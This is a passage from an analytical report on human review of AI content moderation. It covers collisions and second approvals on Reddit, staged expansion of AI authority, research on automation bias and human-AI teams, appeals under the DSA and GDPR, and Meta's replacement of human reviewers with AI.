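Of the moderators, 74.5% had experienced a "collision", in which two people handle the same report at once. Most of them described this as rare or occasional, but it was a frequent nuisance for some large teams. One moderator usually discovers collisions when trying to ban someone who is already banned. Reddit shows who else is active in the queue, but it may not show colleagues using the old version of the site, which 53 of the respondents used.

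### Second approvals and bulk approvals

When two moderators accidentally review the same item, the second one's time is wasted, but a deliberate second approval can prevent a serious mistake. Already, 58% of moderators say they consult colleagues during review, and a team could require a second approval for permanent bans.

Suppose a moderator approves one in ten unjustified bans. If two moderators judge independently and both must approve, only 1% of those bans get through. But if the second moderator copies the first one's verdict half the time, 5.5% do. The second moderator should therefore see the case file but not the first one's verdict or any recommendation from the AI.

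Requiring two approvals also blocks some justified bans. If each moderator approves 90% of justified bans, two moderators deciding independently will both approve only 81%. This is tolerable for permanent bans, since a temporary ban can stay in place while the team discusses a split decision. For ordinary removals, requiring two approvals would double the work and leave more violations up.

Bulk approval weakens human control because one click can approve dozens of AI decisions. Reddit's app has limited bulk actions, and some moderators add more with outside tools. Suppose the AI is wrong about 4% of removals and a moderator confirms 50 at once. If the mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that the batch contains at least one, but the log would still show 50 human approvals.

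Bulk approval makes sense when the items are effectively one case, such as 50 copies of the same scam link, but not when they are different comments that only share a label like "harassment". The software could group only near-identical items and exclude bans from bulk approval. The log should mark bulk approvals so that nobody later counts one as 50 separate reviews.

### Widening authority in stages

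A team can change the AI's level of authority over time. It can begin with a silent trial, in which the model classifies live posts but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. Moderators work as usual, and the team compares their decisions with the model's afterwards. Some of the posts that the model would have removed will never have reached a moderator, so someone must review those separately, ideally mixed with ordinary posts so that the reviewer can't tell which ones the model chose. The team also needs to check a sample of the posts that the model would have left up.

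Suppose the model would have removed 300 comments under one rule, and moderators disagree with 15 of those removals. The observed error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. If that is acceptable, the team could first let the model hold comments under that rule, and later let it remove them. A daily cap on removals, after which the model could only flag comments, would limit the damage if it misread a common phrase.

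Even a trial with no mistakes may prove little about rare actions. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 removals, that is 1%. A community that issues 30 permanent bans a year could see no mistakes all year and still be unable to rule out an error rate of 10%. So a small community can't collect enough evidence to trust the AI alone with the most severe sanctions.

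Moderators stop seeing the cases that the model handles alone, so the team has to keep sampling them. Suppose a team tolerates an error rate of 2% and has a moderator check 50 random removals a week without seeing the model's reasons. If the team reduced the model's authority whenever a week's sample contained at least two errors, it would do so in about one week in four even if the true rate were still 2%. If it required at least four errors, false alarms would occur in about one week in 56, and the team would have about a 75% chance of detecting a jump in the error rate to 10% within a week.

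Other events should reduce the model's authority immediately, before anyone checks a sample. A single wrongful ban might be enough, or several successful appeals about the same phrase. If the supplier updates the model or the team rewrites a rule, the earlier results may no longer apply, so the affected rules should go back to a silent trial.

Reddit is also expanding Rules Hub in stages. According to The Next Web, Reddit promises to keep existing enforcement in place until moderators have helped test and prove the replacements. The article gives no error rate or other standard for that proof, and no result that would make Reddit reverse the expansion.

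Reducing the model's authority creates work, because the cases it used to settle go back to the queue. A team that relies on 500 automatic removals a day can't suddenly review them all. The team could limit the change to the rule that went wrong and have the model hold those posts instead of removing them, but it would still need to know in advance who will review them.

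## Whether human reviewers correct the AI

Escalation, approval and the review queue all rely on reviewers to notice when the AI's decision is wrong. Kath and colleagues, for example, consider human involvement "indispensable for catching model failures" in labelling abusive posts. How well human review works depends on how many of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch and how many of its correct decisions they reverse.

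Suppose the AI is wrong on 30% of the cases it escalates, and reviewers catch 40% of those errors but wrongly reverse 5% of the correct decisions. Out of 1,000 escalated cases, the AI gets 300 wrong, and reviewers fix 120 of them. They also turn 35 of the 700 correct decisions into mistakes. That leaves 215 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 30% to 21.5%.

In general, if the AI is wrong with probability $e$, and reviewers catch a share $d$ of the errors and spoil a share $f$ of the correct decisions, the final error rate is

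$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate $e$ is greater than $f/(d+f)$, which is about 11% here. If the same reviewers checked an AI that was wrong on only 5% of cases, they would raise the error rate to 7.75%. Even when the AI is wrong on 30% of cases, review may not be worth the money. If an error costs $10 and a review costs $1, as in the escalation example, each review prevents 85 cents' worth of errors on average.

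### People and AI as a team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used systems that predate generative AI. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. These teams did better than people working alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

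The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, teams of the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. When the same researchers used the same design to test bird identification, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

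The pattern holds for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The second figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

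Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports having agents gather facts while people judge. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to show an effect. The 2026 analysis found a significant effect, but it was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

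*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. The model got 31% of the questions wrong. The majority human answer was right on less than a third of those, so even perfect escalation to people could not have corrected the rest.

The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident, with a brief explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Such help would be useful if people were making the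 decisions themselves, but a reviewer who only adopts the AI's correct answers does not improve the AI's decisions.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mainly at Google DeepMind, had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker beat people overall, but it was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it had the least confidence, and people did significantly better on those. When people judged those sentences using the AI's search results and quoted evidence, and the AI judged the rest, accuracy across all the sentences reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This required a majority vote among several people for each sentence they judged.

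Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to moderation in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 ordinary users in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single law suggested by AI with a short reason, another saw AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Everyone with AI help got one set of correct advice and one set of deliberately wrong advice.

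The table puts these results into the terms of the example. Its last column assumes an AI that is wrong on 30% of cases.

| People and what they saw | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40% | 5% | 21.5% |
| Jain and colleagues: no help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| Jain and colleagues: evidence only | 64.0% | 20.7% | 25.3% |
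| Sekwenz and colleagues: one suggestion | 46.0% | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues: pros and cons | 74.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |

These people caught more errors than the reviewers in the example, but they also went wrong far more often when the AI was right. With evidence alone, people would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The two experiments aren't comparable because the tasks and the number of possible answers differed. None of the participants were professional moderators, who might reverse fewer correct decisions.

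The only one of these experiments to use professional moderators had more reassuring results. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had coloured tags marking the target of the hate speech and the abusive words. The tags made moderators 7.4% faster, saving 1.34 seconds per post, and did not change their accuracy. Some tags were deliberately wrong, but moderators did no worse on those posts. People made the tags and the errors were simulated, so the study shows how moderators react to this format but gives little evidence of how good a model's tags would be.

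### Why people miss the errors

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A moderator may approve a wrong removal because the AI recommended it, or overlook a threat because the AI didn't flag it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms, along with research on whether people can do this. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the machine's output. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Much of this evidence concerns older systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds automation bias with newer AI tools too, varying with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

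Plausible AI errors reduce reviewers' accuracy the most. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people lost the most accuracy when the AI suggested a wrong law that was close to the right one, and the least when its suggestion had nothing to do with the post. Moderators who catch the AI's absurd mistakes may therefore become too confident that they will also catch subtle ones.

**Anchoring** is a related problem, in which people start from the first account they hear and don't move far enough from it. A case file can cause this without recommending anything. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and others gave more weight to a defendant's risk after seeing a risk score. Listing a user's past removals at the top of a file may likewise affect how a moderator reads an ambiguous phrase.

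An AI's explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to justify a wrong answer often reframed the question or presented selective details, and that people found these explanations convincing. In moderation, *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) surveyed 2,400 people about explanations from a long-obsolete model. They rated the explanations highly, but the persuasive ones could lead them to misjudge whether a post was hateful.

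The Snapchat moderators may have resisted wrong tags because a tag is much easier to check against the post than a fluent paragraph about the poster's intentions. Explanations aren't always harmful, though. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, which makes sense if the AI is usually right.

**Time quotas** make this worse, because agreeing with the AI is usually the fastest way to finish a case. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who rely too much on AI are often weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, not simply being careless. Without explanations, the fastest Snapchat moderator averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45. A 20-second quota would barely affect some moderators but force others to skip checks. Volunteers have no formal quota, but some of those Bajpai and Chandrasekharan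 surveyed treat the queue as a daily checklist to clear, which could have a similar effect.

### A queue of hard and disturbing cases

As AI takes over the easy cases, the ones left for moderators are harder on average. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 38% of the tweets that a detection system scored as most hateful were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Moderators with a queue like this would read constant abuse and still have to decide whether each post broke the rule. The same study simulated a pipeline in which AI selects posts for people to review, and concluded that the staffing levels platforms report are too low to act on most hate speech, so platforms are likely to remain tempted to set tight quotas.

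Automation can reduce the total traumatic material people see while increasing how much each reviewer sees. Suppose 20 reviewers each read 500 posts a day, of which 4% are disturbing. Each sees 20 disturbing posts, and the team sees 400. The company then automates the easy cases and keeps four reviewers, who each read 300 posts a day, 30% of them disturbing. The team's total falls to 360, but each reviewer now sees 90. If the software could also remove copies of known videos without anyone watching them again, exposure would fall further. Exposure depends on which cases the company automates and whether it cuts staff in proportion.

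An AI summary can spare a moderator from watching a violent video, but a moderator who reads only the summary can't tell whether it is wrong. The team could hide the video, like the worst quotations in a case file, until the moderator chooses to open it, and require moderators to open it before imposing a severe sanction. The team could also rotate moderators between disturbing and ordinary cases, which would give them some practice on easy cases as well.

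That practice may matter for skill. Green cites a long-standing argument that automating part of a job makes the rest harder and weakens people's skills. The experiments here were too short to measure such a loss, but Jain and colleagues found that their fact-checkers' accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the group gained experience. Some of that rise may be because better participants stayed on, but practice probably helped. New moderators who never handle ordinary insults may find it harder to recognise unusual ones. The practice queues that Reddit is introducing could partly replace that experience.

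### Which remedies have evidence

Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict has the best support. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people follow its mistakes, and the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. *ComplLLM* (2026) reports a similar result for judging whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All 232 participants could see a rating from an earlier group of raters. They were right 49.8% of the time with only that rating, 60.9% when an AI also pointed out cues the earlier group had tended to miss, and 48.2% when they instead saw a different model's predicted label.

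This suggests that an agent's case file should normally leave out a recommendation. But the benefit may not last. Once Jain and colleagues' participants had more practice, evidence no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. So a team should retest its case files on experienced moderators.

If the AI does recommend something, arguments on both sides seem safer than a single suggestion. Figures from Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that a single suggestion would produce better results only if the AI was right more than about 86% of the time, which is unlikely for escalated cases. When the AI was right, the arguments raised the median decision time from 204 seconds to 236. They also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI suggested too broad a law, 92% of the people who saw both sides chose a severe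 sanction, compared with 81% of those who saw a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. In Jain and colleagues' tests, two opposing AI arguments made no difference, so the format doesn't reliably help.

Having moderators decide before they see the AI's recommendation is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it here is less direct. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance, but they did not test it themselves. It takes moderators longer, but it also records their independent judgment, so if they then change their minds, the team can check whether the change was an improvement.

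The evidence for independent second opinions is stronger. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' tests, individuals given AI evidence were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, while a majority vote among several of them was right on 84.5%. As with second approvals, most teams could afford this only for serious sanctions.

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch AI errors by planting known errors in the queue. If the team plants 50 wrong AI decisions and a reviewer catches 20, the catch rate is 40%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The team also has to plant correct decisions, or a reviewer who reverses everything would look perfect. Old cases are best for this because the result wouldn't affect any current user. Calabrese and colleagues and Sekwenz and colleagues both planted errors in their experiments, so the method works as a measurement. Neither study tested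 whether it also keeps reviewers alert.

Lighter quotas have the least direct evidence, because none of these moderation experiments varied the time limit. But checking sources and weighing both sides take time, so a team can hardly expect moderators to do either if their quota leaves no time for it.

A team could also have people judge the AI in advance instead of reviewing each decision. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to choose keywords for which they would trust an older toxicity classifier. For instance, the model was good at telling whether "you" was part of a personal attack in Wikipedia comments, so a person could let it act on comments containing that word. The chosen keywords raised the model's precision on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. Combining the keywords with the model also beat keyword rules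 without AI on Wikipedia comments, the kind the model had trained on. It did not on Reddit, where showing people a list of words the model often relied on led them to choose worse keywords. The approach can spare moderators a lot of repetitive review, but they still need to test the AI on their own community's posts.

### What an overturn rate can show

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers reverse. In the opening example, reviewers reverse 120 wrong decisions and 35 correct ones per 1,000 cases, so the rate is 15.5%. If they reversed the same share at random, the error rate would rise to about 36%, so a high overturn rate does not prove that review is careful. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight, because people often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms.

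A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose one team's AI is wrong on 3% of cases and its reviewers correct every error. Another team's AI is wrong on 30%, and its reviewers correct only one error in ten. If neither team reverses any correct decisions, both have an overturn rate of 3%. But the first team ends up with no errors, and the second with errors in 27% of its cases.

The blind samples used to measure consistency can also distinguish these teams. Suppose other moderators judge 200 randomly chosen cases from each team without seeing the AI's decision or the first reviewer's. If these moderators are right 90% of the time, they will disagree with about 20 of the first team's final decisions and about 63 of the second team's.

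Some disagreement is normal in grey-zone cases, so two blind moderators should judge each case separately. If they disagree with the reviewed decisions much more often than with each other, the original reviewers are probably approving the AI's mistakes. A few of the blind moderators should gather the facts themselves, without the agent's case file. Otherwise, if the agent missed the decisive page, they could all make the same mistake as the original reviewer, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the decision was correct.

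## Appeals, legal duties and Meta's cuts to human review

Blind samples find mistakes that nobody has complained about. Platforms also learn of some mistakes when users appeal. European law gives users a right to appeal and limits how far a platform can automate its response to appeals. Those limits matter more now that Meta is handing much of its reviewers' work to AI.

### What an appeal adds

An appeal can add facts that neither the agent nor the moderator had. The user might explain that a comment quoted abuse they had received, or that a stranger had taken over their account. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends letting people add such context, and lists satire, awareness-raising and condemnation among the things a first decision may miss. Some users will falsely claim they were joking, so an agent should check the explanation against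 the record.

An appeal also brings in a second decision-maker if someone new reviews the case. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first is as prone to automation bias as any other reviewer. If the same model reassesses the same post with the same prompt, the user gets little more than a repeat of the first decision.

Finally, an appeal is evidence that the platform's decision was wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 comments in a month and 500 of those removals are wrong. If 10% of the people whose comments were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 50 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. About 21% of the appealed removals are wrong, compared with 5% of all removals.

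That difference can determine whether human review helps. Reviewers who correct 40% of errors and wrongly reverse 5% of correct decisions reduce errors only if more than about 11% of the decisions they check are wrong. On this platform, they would add errors if they checked every removal, but reduce them somewhat if they checked only the appeals.

The platform still can't determine its error rate from its appeals. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 21% of appeals succeed and the platform reverses only 0.5% of its removals, while its actual error rate is 5%. The other 450 wrongly removed comments stay down because their authors never appealed.

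One appeal can help many other users. After the Oversight Board's early case about a breast cancer post, Meta improved how its software recognised such posts. According to the Board, in 30 days in early 2023 the change sent 2,500 items to human review that the software would previously have removed. The fix was incomplete, since users were still appealing over similar posts in 2025.

Appeals against removals can't reveal posts that a platform wrongly left up, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers that posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the threats promptly, so the journalist complained to employees she knew. After a first internal review, Meta removed a sexual insult but left the threats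 up. It banned the account only after a second review. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

Other users want to appeal but can't. The Board received more than 750 public comments in that case, many from people who said they could not appeal a ban or never learned the reason for it. Many also believed software had decided their appeals. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments don't measure how common these problems are. But the overturn rate also leaves out anyone who can't reach the appeal form.

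Speed makes this worse because automated removals can pile up quickly enough to disable an account, as the Board's earlier paper warns. A platform could prevent some of this damage by not counting a removal towards a ban while an appeal is pending.

### What European law requires of a person

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on how online platforms handle content. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data and has a rule on automated decisions about people.

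| Provision | What the platform must do | What a person must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15 | Report at least once a year on complaints, reversals, and the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools | Nothing | What counts as an error |
| DSA, Article 17 | Give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content or suspends their account | Nothing, since software can write the statement | How detailed the reasons must be |
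| DSA, Article 20(6) | Decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means | Take some part in the decision | How large a part |
| DSA, Article 21 | Engage in good faith with an independent dispute body that the user chooses | The body needs relevant expertise | Whether the platform will follow the result, which isn't binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Avoid solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | Intervene on request, if the exception is a contract or consent | Whether losing a post or an account is significant enough |

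A statement of reasons under Article 17 has to give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the content broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. Where it applies, it must also disclose whether automation found the content or helped decide the case. An author told that a filter had matched "europoor" to a list of slurs would know exactly what to contest in an appeal, unlike one told only "you broke our rules."

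Article 20(6) matters most for dividing the work between people and AI. Read loosely, it would let an agent write the file and recommend a result for a reviewer to approve within seconds, while a strict reading would require a person to reconsider the case. The DSA's preamble favours the strict reading, since it calls for human review where a platform uses automated means to handle complaints. But it doesn't specify what the review must involve or whether the reviewer may see the AI's recommendation first.

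Article 20 also partly covers posts that a platform wrongly leaves up, because people who report illegal content can complain if the platform doesn't act. It is less clear whether people can complain if they reported a post only for breaking the platform's own rules. Users have at least six months to complain, and complaining is free.

A dispute body under Article 21 normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Three months is too long to wait for a comment to be restored to an ongoing discussion, so the procedure is better suited to challenging bans.

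According to European Commission figures, users have challenged roughly 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies handled a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned about half of the decisions in the cases they closed. Like the 21% in the example, these rates cover only decisions that someone chose to challenge, so they don't mean that platforms get a third or a half of all cases wrong.

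Outsiders could learn more from the error rates reported under Article 15 if companies measured errors with blind samples. A company that counts only successful appeals as errors will report a much lower rate. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. That should expose a model that does badly in Maltese, but the requirement doesn't cover languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic and Swahili.

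Under the GDPR, a ban that costs someone their income is more likely to count as a significant effect than the removal of one comment. A platform might also argue that it needs automated moderation to perform its contract with users. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make that argument easier by letting a contract justify a solely automated decision even if a person could have made it. The proposed change is to data protection law, so the DSA's rule on appeals would still apply.

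Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are largely exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21, and this exemption covers most Mastodon servers. The DSA defines content moderation as something providers do and doesn't mention volunteers. It is therefore unclear how far Reddit must treat a removal by a subreddit's moderators, or by a tool they control such as Rules Hub, as its own decision.

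### How Meta replaced human review

Meta (2026) announced on March 19 that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods. It also said it would rely less on outside vendors. These have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

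Meta promised to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts but made no such promise about appeals against the removal of a single post. In the EU, Article 20(6) covers both kinds of appeal.

The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of human review requests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. That share excludes the many cases that older software already settled without a person. For some types of content, Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten review requests by the end of 2026. Informants said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality.

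Some employees already had doubts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too weak for such a rapid change. Meta was also replacing the underlying model, Google's Gemini, with its own Muse Spark, which was a reason to repeat the tests before expanding the system.

The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, in the spring. The cuts affected the integrity teams, which deal with threats such as disinformation and harassment, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

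On November 25 the Guardian published accounts from several unnamed Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone.

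Besides the AI's trouble with nuance, the employees described frequent wrongful removals and said that even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anybody who can help with a complicated case. They also said the company was losing both low-paid contractors and full-time staff who handle complex cases. If that is right, Meta is cutting both groups rather than keeping people for ambiguous cases and automating the rest.

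The employees' accounts are specific, but neither they nor the takedown counts cited by the Guardian can show how often the AI is wrong. The counts come from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, which documented 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the report doesn't give the number that involved AI. Meta said that most of the Brazilian takedowns followed court orders or electoral rules. Some of the increase might also come from more people knowing where to report an incident.

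### What Meta's averages leave out

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. It had given the same figures in June, so either the later tests produced identical results or the "latest tests" were at least five months old, while the system was changing quickly. Meta has not published the data behind these figures.

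Even if the figures are accurate, the AI could be worse on the cases that most need judgment, as in this invented example of 1,000 decisions.

| Who decides | Mistakes in 950 ordinary cases | Mistakes in 50 hard cases | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI | 57 | 30 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the hard cases. Meta's own results suggest that performance varies a lot. If mistakes fell by over 60% for sexual solicitation and by only 13% on average, the improvement elsewhere must have been smaller, and in some categories the AI may have done worse than people. (The March tests may have measured something different, so this is only a rough inference.)

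In grey-zone cases, what counts as a mistake also depends on whose answer the test treats as correct.

As with hard cases, a large gain in English could outweigh losses in many smaller languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but this measures coverage, not accuracy. The EFF, citing documents leaked by whistleblower Frances Haugen, says Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted most of what Arabic speakers wrote. The figure is old and concerns earlier software, but it shows how bad moderation can get in one language while a company's overall numbers look good.

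The average doesn't measure performance on appeals either. Appealed cases contain more errors than other cases and often involve new facts, so a model that does well on first decisions might do badly on them. A 10% increase in violations found also doesn't show how many remain. If people found 50 out of every 100 violations and the AI found 10% more, it would find 55 and still miss 45.

### What the EFF and the Oversight Board want

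In July 2026 the EFF made eight recommendations. It wants companies to use automation to help moderators, not replace them, and to disclose when they use it. It says companies should also audit their systems for bias, particularly in low-resource languages and conflict zones, check their vendors regularly, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to add context to an appeal, and human moderators should decide it promptly. In the last two recommendations, the EFF asks lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation and not to dictate platforms' design to favour or disfavour particular speech.

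On appeals, the EFF's rule goes further than Article 20(6), which requires only that the decision not be solely automated. The Oversight Board asks for less than the EFF. In its June decision, it says platforms should let users give written reasons and should disclose the role of automation, but should prioritise human review "in edge cases". That would save reviewers much time, but the system would have to recognise edge cases, which is the same unsolved problem as deciding what to escalate. It would also be harder for outsiders to check than the EFF's rule.

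An intermediate option would let AI grant appeals on its own but require a person to reject them. The AI would correct obvious mistakes at once, and reviewers would see only the appeals it did not grant. Article 20(6), read literally, forbids even this, because it covers every decision on a complaint, including those in the user's favour. A platform would also have to watch for people who learn which excuses get the AI to grant an appeal.

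The Board is open to automation. Its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, respond to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They think that better AI could reduce wrongful removals, give users clearer explanations and spare reviewers some of the worst material. Their concerns include how AI handles sarcasm, coded language and fast-moving crises, and they urge Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones. They also call for independent oversight and offer the Board for the job, which gives them an interest in that recommendation. Their request for published results is still convincing, because nobody outside Meta can otherwise check the 13% figure.

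### Where new human decisions will come from

According to heise, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that Meta has fewer and fewer of the reviewers whose decisions it learns from.

Old decisions become less useful for training as language changes, so someone who knows a new slur has to judge posts that use it before the model can learn from those judgments. How people make these judgments matters more than how many they make. If a reviewer sees the AI's decision and approves it in a few seconds, the training data records the AI's decision as a human one. A later model could then learn the earlier model's mistakes and still score well on a test built from the same data.

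Appeals alone would also be lopsided training data, because they mostly concern removals that users objected to. A model trained on them learns something about removing too much but little about the threats it missed.

A better source would be the blind samples a platform needs anyway to measure its errors. Suppose Meta checked 400 of its AI's decisions a month in each of 80 languages, with two reviewers separately spending three minutes on each case. That would measure an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points in every language. It would take 3,200 hours a month, or about 20 full-time reviewers, compared with the roughly 15,000 that Lykouris and Weng cite for 2023.

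Meta says that experts will train and evaluate its systems, but it hasn't said how many it will keep or whether they will judge cases without seeing the AI's answer. It could easily pay for 20 jobs, but having two fluent reviewers per language takes up to 160 different people, who need to moderate often enough to stay good at it. A company that has disbanded its teams may struggle to find them.
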